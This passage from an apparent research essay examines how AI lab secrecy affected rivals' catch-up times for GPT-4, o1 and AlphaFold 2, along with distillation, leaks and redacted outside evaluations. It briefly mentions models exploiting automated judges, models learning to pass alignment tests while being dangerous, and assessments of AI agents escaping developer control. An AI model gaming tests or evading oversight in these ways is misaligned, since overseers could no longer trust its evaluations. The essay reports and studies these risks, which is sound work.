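| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 8 months |

These lags are two to four times as long as Epoch AI's averages of three and a half to four months. They also suggest a different history, in which open-weight developers caught up with o1 much faster than with GPT-4 but have not obviously become any faster since then. Four cases are too few to establish a trend, and the lag for GPT-4 is sensitive to small errors. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within 0.3 points of GPT-4 in June 2024, a month before Llama 3.1 405B passed it.

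### Tuning to benchmarks

Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, than their public results suggest. A plausible reason is that their developers work harder to raise scores on well-known public tests. If so, an open-weight model may match a closed one on the index but be less useful for unfamiliar work.

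Private tests may be biased in the other direction. Testers who want to keep their questions secret may use an outside company that hosts a Chinese model rather than send the questions to the model's developer. If that company runs the model with different settings or lower-precision arithmetic, the model may do worse than it would on the developer's own servers. This could account for part of the extra gap on private tests.

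### Changes in the index

Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds benchmarks or results, so the gap between two existing models can change. In the data for its October 2025 study, o3 was about six points behind GPT-5, but by May 2026 it was 2.7 points behind, although neither model had changed. The average gap between open and closed models was seven points in the first study and eight in the second, but these figures can't show that the gap grew, because a point did not mean the same thing in both.

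Revisions can change who was ahead. The data used in the study of Chinese models ended in December 2025 and had GPT-5.2 two points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but in the May 2026 data GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. The later data also put an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 two weeks before Claude 3 Opus, which The Decoder credits with ending GPT-4's lead. That would shorten GPT-4's year at the top only slightly, but it would mean that Google caught up before Anthropic.

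The index also leaves out models with too few public results. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, during the period of the second open-weight study, but the model had no score in the May data. In October 2025 Epoch AI said the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was, because strong open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b did not yet have scores.

### Models that labs have not released

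All these figures date a capability from a model's release, but a lab may have had the model for months before that. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. Its May 2026 data do not include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and given to selected partners to find security flaws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss figures also include unreleased models that outperformed every model they were selling.

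Leaving out a strong new model makes the current gap in ability look too small, but it doesn't necessarily change the current lag in months. Kimi K2.6's five-month lag is counted from Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The true lag was longer if a lab already had a model as good as Kimi K2.6 before then, but Mythos Preview's ability in April 2026 doesn't affect it. Mythos Preview will matter once an open-weight model reaches its level, because a lag measured from a later public release would then be too short.

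Rivals also wait between finishing a model and releasing it. If both sides wait equally long, the delays cancel out and the measured lag is right. Otherwise, it is off by the difference between the two delays, which outsiders can rarely calculate because developers seldom announce when they finished training.

OpenAI did disclose that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It then spent about seven months testing and adjusting the model before releasing it. GPT-4 therefore stayed ahead for about 19 months counting from the end of training, rather than 12 counting from the release, unless a rival was also holding back an equally good model, as DeepMind had earlier held back Gopher.

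## Did withholding details slow rivals?

Comparing how long rivals took to catch up before and after 2023 can't show whether secrecy slowed them, because computing power, money and the number of competitors also changed. For example, OpenAI published GPT-3's design, and the first open replica took 23 months. DeepSeek released a model comparable to o1 about four months after o1-preview, even though OpenAI had kept o1's method secret.

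In case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that the final training run for OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3, cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of what OpenAI had spent two years earlier. Part of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. More companies could also afford to compete. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 30 times GPT-3's compute.

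A lab trying to match o1 could also start from a model it already had, whereas matching GPT-3 had meant paying for an enormous pretraining run. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, compared with $5.3 million for pretraining its base model.

It is more useful to ask how much time or money one piece of information would save one rival. Cottier did this for GPT-3 and the models that followed it.

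### What information about GPT-3 was worth

The table gives Cottier's best guesses, with 90% confidence intervals, of what rivals gained from the hyperparameters and papers OpenAI published and what they lost because it did not publish its training code or data.

| Information | Rival | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (published) | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | Saved 8% of the compute | 1% to 20% |
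| Training code (withheld) | EleutherAI | Would have saved two months | One to six months |
| Training code (withheld) | Meta | Would have saved two weeks | One to six weeks |
| A large dataset and the code to prepare it (withheld) | EleutherAI | Would have saved four weeks | One to ten weeks |
| The GPT-3 and scaling-law papers (published) | Any other lab | Saved six months | One to 18 months |

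These estimates are rough, and the 8% figure is an example. A researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that finding good settings takes perhaps 10% of a project's compute, while Cottier's own intuition was 35%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, then halved the result because a replicator could have started from settings published for similar models. For a replica of GPT-3, he put the saving at about $440,000. His estimate of the time EleutherAI saved by copying GPT-3's settings is two weeks in one place and a month in another.

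Code was more useful to EleutherAI than to Meta because EleutherAI had fewer resources. Most of its contributors worked part-time, and they spent more than a year on their training software, while the log of Meta's project covers about 11 weeks. Cottier thought the leading labs would gain least from code because they already had their own.

The last row concerns a discovery rather than a tool. OpenAI's scaling-law research, published a few months before GPT-3, had shown that a model's loss falls predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters. GPT-3 then showed how useful a model scaled up this way could be. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build one. According to Rethink Priorities, they held back because they didn't know how much they would gain.

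Cottier had some evidence for the six-month figure. He calculated, mainly from earlier growth in training compute, that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than expected. But Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". DeepMind would probably have built a similar model anyway, but later.

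Labs can also delay revealing a discovery. Cottier believes OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in about October 2019 and needed three months to test it and write the paper. OpenAI published in May 2020, so he puts the deliberate delay at four months. A senior OpenAI employee confirmed to Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back, and described the strain of knowing someone else might publish first. DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year, nine months longer than Cottier thinks it needed to. He believes both delays slowed other labs but doesn't estimate by how much.

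These estimates suggest that hiding the fact that something works delays a capable rival by months, compared with weeks for hiding settings or code. If so, the technical reports published since 2023 leave out the less valuable kind of information. A company can withhold a model's parameter count, but selling the model shows everyone what it can do. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on important papers may slow rivals more than the missing figures in Google's model reports, because it can delay the release of ideas that nobody else has had.

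The numbers are too uncertain to establish the pattern. EleutherAI's interval for code runs from one to six months, entirely within the interval for the papers. Cottier acknowledged that many of his conclusions rest on logical arguments and intuition rather than hard evidence. He also studied a method that OpenAI had largely published, so he could estimate the value of individual details but not how much rivals would have been set back if OpenAI had hidden the whole method.

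### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1's results but withheld most of the method. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning, which it said had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. It also published a few examples of o1-preview's reasoning.

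OpenAI did not explain what o1's training rewarded, which problems it used or how much compute it took. In the introduction to o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) described the training in one sentence that mentioned only reinforcement learning and chains of thought. Customers couldn't study the model's full reasoning either, because OpenAI hid it.

DeepSeek therefore knew roughly what OpenAI had done and that it worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes what its researchers still had to work out.

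| Question | What OpenAI disclosed in September 2024 | What DeepSeek found |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of training? | Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought | The same, using GRPO, which it had published that February |
| What should it reward? | Nothing | Correct final answers, checked by fixed rules |
| How large must the starting model be? | Nothing | Models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed at first; models of 32 billion and more improved greatly |
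| Does the model need examples of reasoning first? | Nothing | No, though a few thousand made its answers easier to read |
| How long should it think? | Accuracy rises with thinking time, on a graph without units | Up to 32,768 tokens at first, later 65,536 |

DeepSeek also spent time on its two failed ideas, step-by-step rewards and tree search. OpenAI researchers had published encouraging results on step-by-step rewards in 2023, but DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or automatically judge whether it was correct, and models learned to exploit the judge. Tree search failed because text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a model that reliably recognised promising continuations. OpenAI's o1 announcement may have made such ideas more attractive by reporting that the model reached 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts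 at each problem.

One of DeepSeek's experiments shows how much an undisclosed setting can matter. It compared GRPO with PPO, an older and widely used reinforcement learning method, on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, the default in most public software, but came close to GRPO when the researchers changed that setting to 1.0. A team that trusted the default might have given up on a method that worked, which would have been a bigger loss than the compute for a few extra trials.

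DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. On the 2025 competition, whose problems came out after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%. The gap was wider on a test of factual questions, where R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. DeepSeek had matched o1's new skill, reasoning, more closely than the rest of the model.

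Judging by the dates, secrecy delayed R1 by at most about 118 days. This excludes the time DeepSeek would have needed for training even if OpenAI had published its full method on the first day: about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 for the reasoning stages of R1, or less than 12 days altogether. The delay was probably much shorter, because DeepSeek also had to collect some 80,000 problems with checkable answers and build software to train on them. It needed the V3 base model too, whose pretraining took about 54 days at the reported number of chips, though DeepSeek may have begun that run before September.

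Other labs caught up faster, at least in part. Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ-32B in late November, 11 weeks after the announcement. It solved 50.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, more than o1-preview's 44.6%, but scored only 54.5% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with o1-preview's 73.3%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and it didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025. If the rumour is true, OpenAI's secrecy didn't cause most of that delay.

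DeepSeek may have been testing reinforcement learning for reasoning before OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning raised the AIME score of a small mathematics model, Qwen2-Math-7B, to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba tuned to follow instructions. Alibaba released the model in August 2024, before o1 came out, so it couldn't have learned from o1's answers. The paper does not make clear whether DeepSeek also ran the experiment before then. If it did, OpenAI's announcement confirmed an idea that DeepSeek was already testing.

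Hiding the chain of thought probably protected OpenAI better than hiding the training method. DeepSeek tried two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on AIME, while training it on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, brought it to 72.6%. Those examples contained roughly four billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining. If o1 had shown its full reasoning, rivals could have collected such examples from September 2024 instead of having to wait for DeepSeek to release R1 in January 2025.

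R1 also allows a comparison between a published method and one kept hidden at almost the same time. Well-funded labs needed weeks or months to follow o1, whose method was hidden. Four days after DeepSeek published R1's method, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that they had reproduced its central effect in a small model that played a number game, for about $30 of computing. Their model was not as capable as R1, but the comparison shows that secrecy most effectively excludes people who can't afford to try several methods to find the right one.

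### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting protein structures at the end of 2020, more than seven months before DeepMind published the full method. Before then, outsiders knew that the model compared related protein sequences using attention, then predicted the three-dimensional structure directly, with a component designed to treat a protein the same way however it is rotated. They didn't know the exact architecture, what errors the training penalised or which training techniques DeepMind had used.

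An academic team led from the University of Washington built its own version, RoseTTAFold, from this outline and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its paper. Epoch AI cites the case as evidence that a small team can largely rebuild a breakthrough from limited public information. RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted structures match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

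The academics were still ten points behind DeepMind seven months after learning that the problem could be solved, and roughly how. This doesn't fit the pattern in Cottier's estimates, where a rival who knows that something works needs only weeks to fill in the details. A likely reason is that GPT-3's rivals already had most of the method, whereas AlphaFold 2 combined several new techniques. Nobody can tell how much longer the academics would have needed, because DeepMind then published its paper and code.

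The academics may also have lacked computing power, though the evidence is unclear. Epoch AI calculates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. This figure is based on 64 V100 chips running for four weeks at 30% utilisation, which implies a top speed of about 31 trillion operations per second for each chip. Epoch AI's general guide to such estimates uses 125 trillion for the same chip, which would raise the total to 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice AlphaFold 2's. The uncertainty is too large to tell from this case whether the academics were short of compute or of knowledge.

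### How knowledge spread without papers

Rivals can learn where to spend their money from an announcement even if it includes no technical details. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister did in 1954. Developers also picked up techniques from open-weight models and shared software. They could also hire competitors' staff, read leaks or train on a competitor's output.

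Labs can also gain knowledge that rivals withhold by hiring their researchers. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that such researchers know more than papers or code contain, because they have run enormous experiments and can judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Someone who knows that a popular idea failed at their last lab could save a new employer months of work without taking any documents.

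Anthropic itself began this way in 2021, when Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and several colleagues left OpenAI to found it. They left well before OpenAI trained GPT-4, so they couldn't have brought its design with them, but they knew how OpenAI scaled up its models. Three years later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so labs there have few ways to prevent such moves.

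Hiring explains less of how Chinese labs kept up. According to Epoch AI, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. People who move between labs mostly spread knowledge among companies that already have plenty of computing power.

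**Leaks.** In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it described as the model's design. By its account, GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which it used about 280 billion for each token. OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, using some 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. OpenAI has never confirmed this, but the numbers are at least consistent with one another and with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

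6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the leaked account is accurate, OpenAI kept the main facts about GPT-4's design secret for only four months, but GPT-4 stayed in the lead for about eight months after that. Rivals also didn't need to copy the design. Google had published research on mixtures of experts years earlier, and Meta matched GPT-4 in 2024 with a conventional model that used all its parameters for every token. The leak didn't include the learning rate or the contents of the dataset, so it can't show how much a complete description would have helped rivals.

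A rival can use distillation to learn from a model's answers without knowing anything about the model's architecture. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output. It alleged that MiniMax alone had more than 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that if each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach smaller models to reason like R1.

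Developers often use distillation on their own models, as Meta did with Llama 4. It isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Public data doesn't establish how much Chinese labs have gained from distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it lets a lab get close to a leading model's general abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Part of its evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers used other techniques too, so distillation accounts for at most that saving. Distillation works less well for smaller models. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's output scored 72.6% on AIME with 32 billion parameters but only 28.9% with 1.5 billion.

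A lab can't prevent distillation by leaving details out of a technical report. It has to hide the model's reasoning, block suspicious accounts or withhold its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Those measures may slow rivals more than keeping the architecture secret, but they make the product less useful or keep the lab from selling it.

### How much depends on compute

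If rivals fall behind mainly because they have fewer chips, secrecy can't explain much of the gap. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

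The period term measures the effect of methods that spread through the whole field. The company term measures how much better one developer's models do than others with the same compute and release period. The remainder covers effects specific to a single model. We can convert the company term into an equivalent amount of extra compute. DeepSeek's term is 0.28, so its models did as well as small developers' models would with about 2.3 times the compute (10^(0.28/0.79)). Microsoft had the second-highest term, 1.41, equivalent to about 60 times the compute.

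These advantages are large, but they mattered little for the best models. The left-hand side of the equation rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the top model early in the data, and GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 of this to compute, 0.7 to shared methods and only 0.3 to differences between companies. These add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict. Company advantages mattered more for small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, and company methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared methods did.

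This result is weaker because OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure were ten times lower and the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute would account for 2.1 of the rise instead of 2.9, and would still be the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that source, and reached the same conclusion.

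The company term includes the effects of good engineering, better data and stronger models to learn from, as well as secrets. Microsoft, for instance, has explained publicly that it trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models. A rival could know exactly what methods such a company uses and still be unable to carry them out as well.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, including o1, which probably introduced the most important new method of the period, because the researchers had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models, compute explained less of frontier progress, though it remained the largest factor.

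Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI argues that copying can't close such a gap because the leaders can copy too, especially from labs that publish their work. Even a rival that learned a new method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

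Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and concludes that copying hasn't spared them the cost of research. But this could also be evidence that secrecy works, because these labs could presumably skip some of those experiments if they knew everything their American competitors had learned. The amount of compute they use doesn't show how many, because they also test ideas of their own and methods that don't transfer easily from one lab's hardware to another's.

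### GPT-4's year in the lead

GPT-4 is the strongest evidence that secrecy slowed rivals. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in detail but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4. Google had invented the transformer, designed its own chips and declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, so it had the skill, money and motive to compete. Yet neither Google nor anyone else released a better model for about a year, and no model since has led for as long.

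But a rival working at OpenAI's pace would have needed most of that year even with a complete description. According to SemiAnalysis, training took OpenAI about three months, and the company spent seven more testing and adjusting the model. A rival that received the full method on the day of release and had enough chips ready would have finished in January 2024 at that pace. Google and Anthropic overtook GPT-4 only one or two months later. If the rival had spent just two months on testing, it could have finished in August 2023, and secrecy might account for six or seven months of the lead.

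Google had also used less compute. PaLM 2, its May 2023 response to GPT-4, took about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to the leaked figures, roughly a third of the estimate for GPT-4. It is hard to know whether Google would have trained a larger model sooner if OpenAI had published GPT-4's compute. Cottier's account of GPT-3 suggests that it might have, since Google's labs had the means to scale up then but didn't know how well scaling would work. By 2023, though, they already had evidence from GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM.

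DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, came within a point of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens with 21 billion active parameters, which works out at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Better methods could evidently replace a great deal of compute, but OpenAI probably didn't have those methods in 2022, or it would have had little reason to spend so much. Publishing GPT-4's recipe would have given rivals a way to build it that only a few of them could have afforded.

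OpenAI more clearly benefited from keeping quiet about GPT-4 during the seven months of testing. Most competitors didn't yet know how good the model was, so OpenAI had a head start on them.

The effect of secrecy is hardest to assess for methods that a lab has never announced. Outsiders could measure how long rivals took to respond to GPT-4, o1 and AlphaFold 2 because each began with a public result. If a lab has found a cheaper way to train its models and told nobody, rivals may take years to find it, and no index will show the delay. Anthropic evidently thinks it has such information, since it redacted evidence from METR's 2026 assessment on the grounds that the evidence could speed up other developers. The only estimate here of the delay from hiding a discovery altogether is Cottier's six months, with an interval of one to 18 months.

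## What can outsiders still find out?

A rival lab that wants to know how a model works can run its own experiments, hire someone who helped build the model, or train on the model's answers. Most scientists, safety researchers and users can do none of these. Labs have begun to show some unpublished details to selected evaluators, and European law entitles officials to ask for them, but neither group can freely pass them on.

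### Science with closed models

In March 2026 Michaelov and colleagues identified three obstacles to drawing reliable conclusions from a closed model, where researchers can see the text that goes in and comes out but not what happens in between.

A company can change a model without changing its name. In one test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked whether numbers were prime, and scores differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the test originally contained only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They suspected that OpenAI had changed the models' default guess rather than their mathematical ability. OpenAI has since retired those two versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

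A company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model behind its chatbot. If the chatbot gets better at arithmetic, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the company connected it to a calculator.

Finally, most closed models return only text, while many tests need the probabilities the model gives to possible words. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher might describe a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater to use instead. The model should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the filling, even if neither is its first choice. Doctors would need similar numbers to judge how sure a model is of a diagnosis, because a percentage the model writes in its answer may not match the probabilities it calculated. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21 Labs'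 Jurassic-1 that lets users look up the probability of any token they choose.

How much these obstacles matter depends on what a researcher wants to show:

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Find a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how well a model performs | Only if its version stays fixed | Yes |
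| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the added software | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its output | Only if the company also provides more than text | Yes |
| Explain it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; this may also take training data or code |

Some results are impossible to interpret without the training data, even if the weights are public. Shortly after GPT-4's release, the software engineer Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems on the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten that dated from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If it had been equally good at both groups, the chance that its ten successes would all be old problems was about 1 in 185,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and the model may have memorised published solutions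 to the older problems. But the recent problems may also have been harder. Someone with the training data could at least check whether it contained the old problems. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the perfect score came from memory rather than programming skill.

The Llama and DeepSeek models pose the same problem, because Meta and DeepSeek released the weights without the training data. Researchers can search the training text of fully open models such as OLMo, but these are less capable than the models most people use. Michaelov and colleagues advise scientists to use open models where possible, and to keep closed ones for purposes such as studying how popular chatbots affect people. This is sensible advice for anyone studying how language models work, but if scientists followed it, only the companies that own the most capable models would study how those models work.

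A fuller GPT-4 report would have solved only part of this problem. To interpret a test result, scientists need a stable version of the model, its output probabilities and its training data more than they need its learning rate.

### Measuring a model from outside

Outsiders can use a model's output probabilities to work out part of its architecture, which gives labs a reason to restrict them. In its last step, a language model turns a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the width of the network, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. There may be tens of thousands of tokens, but every score is a combination of the same *h* numbers, so at most *h* lists of scores can be mathematically independent, however many an outsider collects.

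In March 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind used this fact to measure OpenAI's models. The team reconstructed lists of scores from the limited probabilities that OpenAI's API provided and counted how many lists were independent. For less than $20 in queries, it found that two older models, ada and babbage, were 1,024 and 2,048 units wide. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but, at OpenAI's request, did not publish it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder to use. Such changes protect the architecture but can also remove numbers that scientists need for other work.

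### What users want to know

People who only use AI may want different information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. All three groups wanted transparency mainly to ensure accuracy and privacy. Only 28% of users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

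The sample was not representative, since the researchers recruited most users and builders through an online research platform and most policymakers through acquaintances. But the result makes sense, because knowing how many layers a model has would do little to help someone check whether an answer is correct.

### The trade-off for safety

Bostrom's argument about close races implies that secrecy could make AI safer if it gave the leading lab more time and the lab used that time to test and improve its safeguards. But secrecy also means fewer people can find the lab's mistakes. Outside safety researchers can send prompts to a closed model and study its answers, but they can't examine its internal workings. They can examine those of open-weight models, but these models are usually some months behind, and the findings may not apply to the leading ones.

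The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says AI risks are harder to manage partly because developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. It also warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Most of what labs still publish is test results, so outsiders have to rely on this weak evidence with little of the information they would need to check it.

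Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss figures, but she wrote this essay in a personal capacity. The same problem arose with Codeforces, where a model that had memorised programming problems might disappoint a customer. The stakes are higher with alignment tests, because a model that has learned to pass them may look safe when it is dangerous.

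The trade-off is harder for some kinds of information than for others. A lab could say whether it had trained a model on a particular safety test without revealing much about how to build the model. A full description of what the training rewarded would help safety researchers more, because they could look for bad incentives in it, but rivals could copy it. Token counts are useful to rivals but of little use to safety researchers. Labs could therefore keep most of their lead while publishing more for the sake of safety, though not everything outside researchers would like to see.

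### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic has tried to avoid the trade-off by showing confidential information to a few outsiders. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators are to study this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, but can still require some redactions.

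METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a demanding test of this arrangement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

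METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

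Outsiders can roughly estimate this speed by testing released models, but they can't see what causes it. METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Internal records of compute, staff and AI use would be especially helpful for checking that guess, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so readers have to rely on its judgement as well as its honesty.

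Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away. Neither he nor his critics can check this against the redacted evidence.

Cotra had raised a more general objection in September. Auditing works best when there are agreed standards, but companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Evaluators must therefore use their own judgement, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop standards from those judgements if it can't see what they are based on.

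Inside access has still allowed METR to correct the public record. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version alone would have had little reason to suspect this.

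METR has also been free to criticise. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey, including its sample size and question framing. Anthropic had shown METR the survey questions, some internal monitoring results, and five passages missing from the public version.

Redactions don't always get in the way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control. It states that, apart from exceptions it points out, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference, since an account of how a lab supervises its agents is less useful to competitors than evidence of why its research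 is speeding up.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

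The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. Proposals under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Another person told Reuters that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

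Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said those it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications, but it reserves the right to check and approve reports from firms still unfamiliar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally cuts only confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that the cuts were large. One source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

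Under either company's approach, the lab can still remove what it considers confidential. METR's assessment, published three weeks later, showed that these removals can include most of the key evidence, even if the evaluator writes its own conclusions. Stronger terms are possible, since Reuters saw a contract stating that labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

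The fear of leaks has some basis, since an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets would be an attractive target. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

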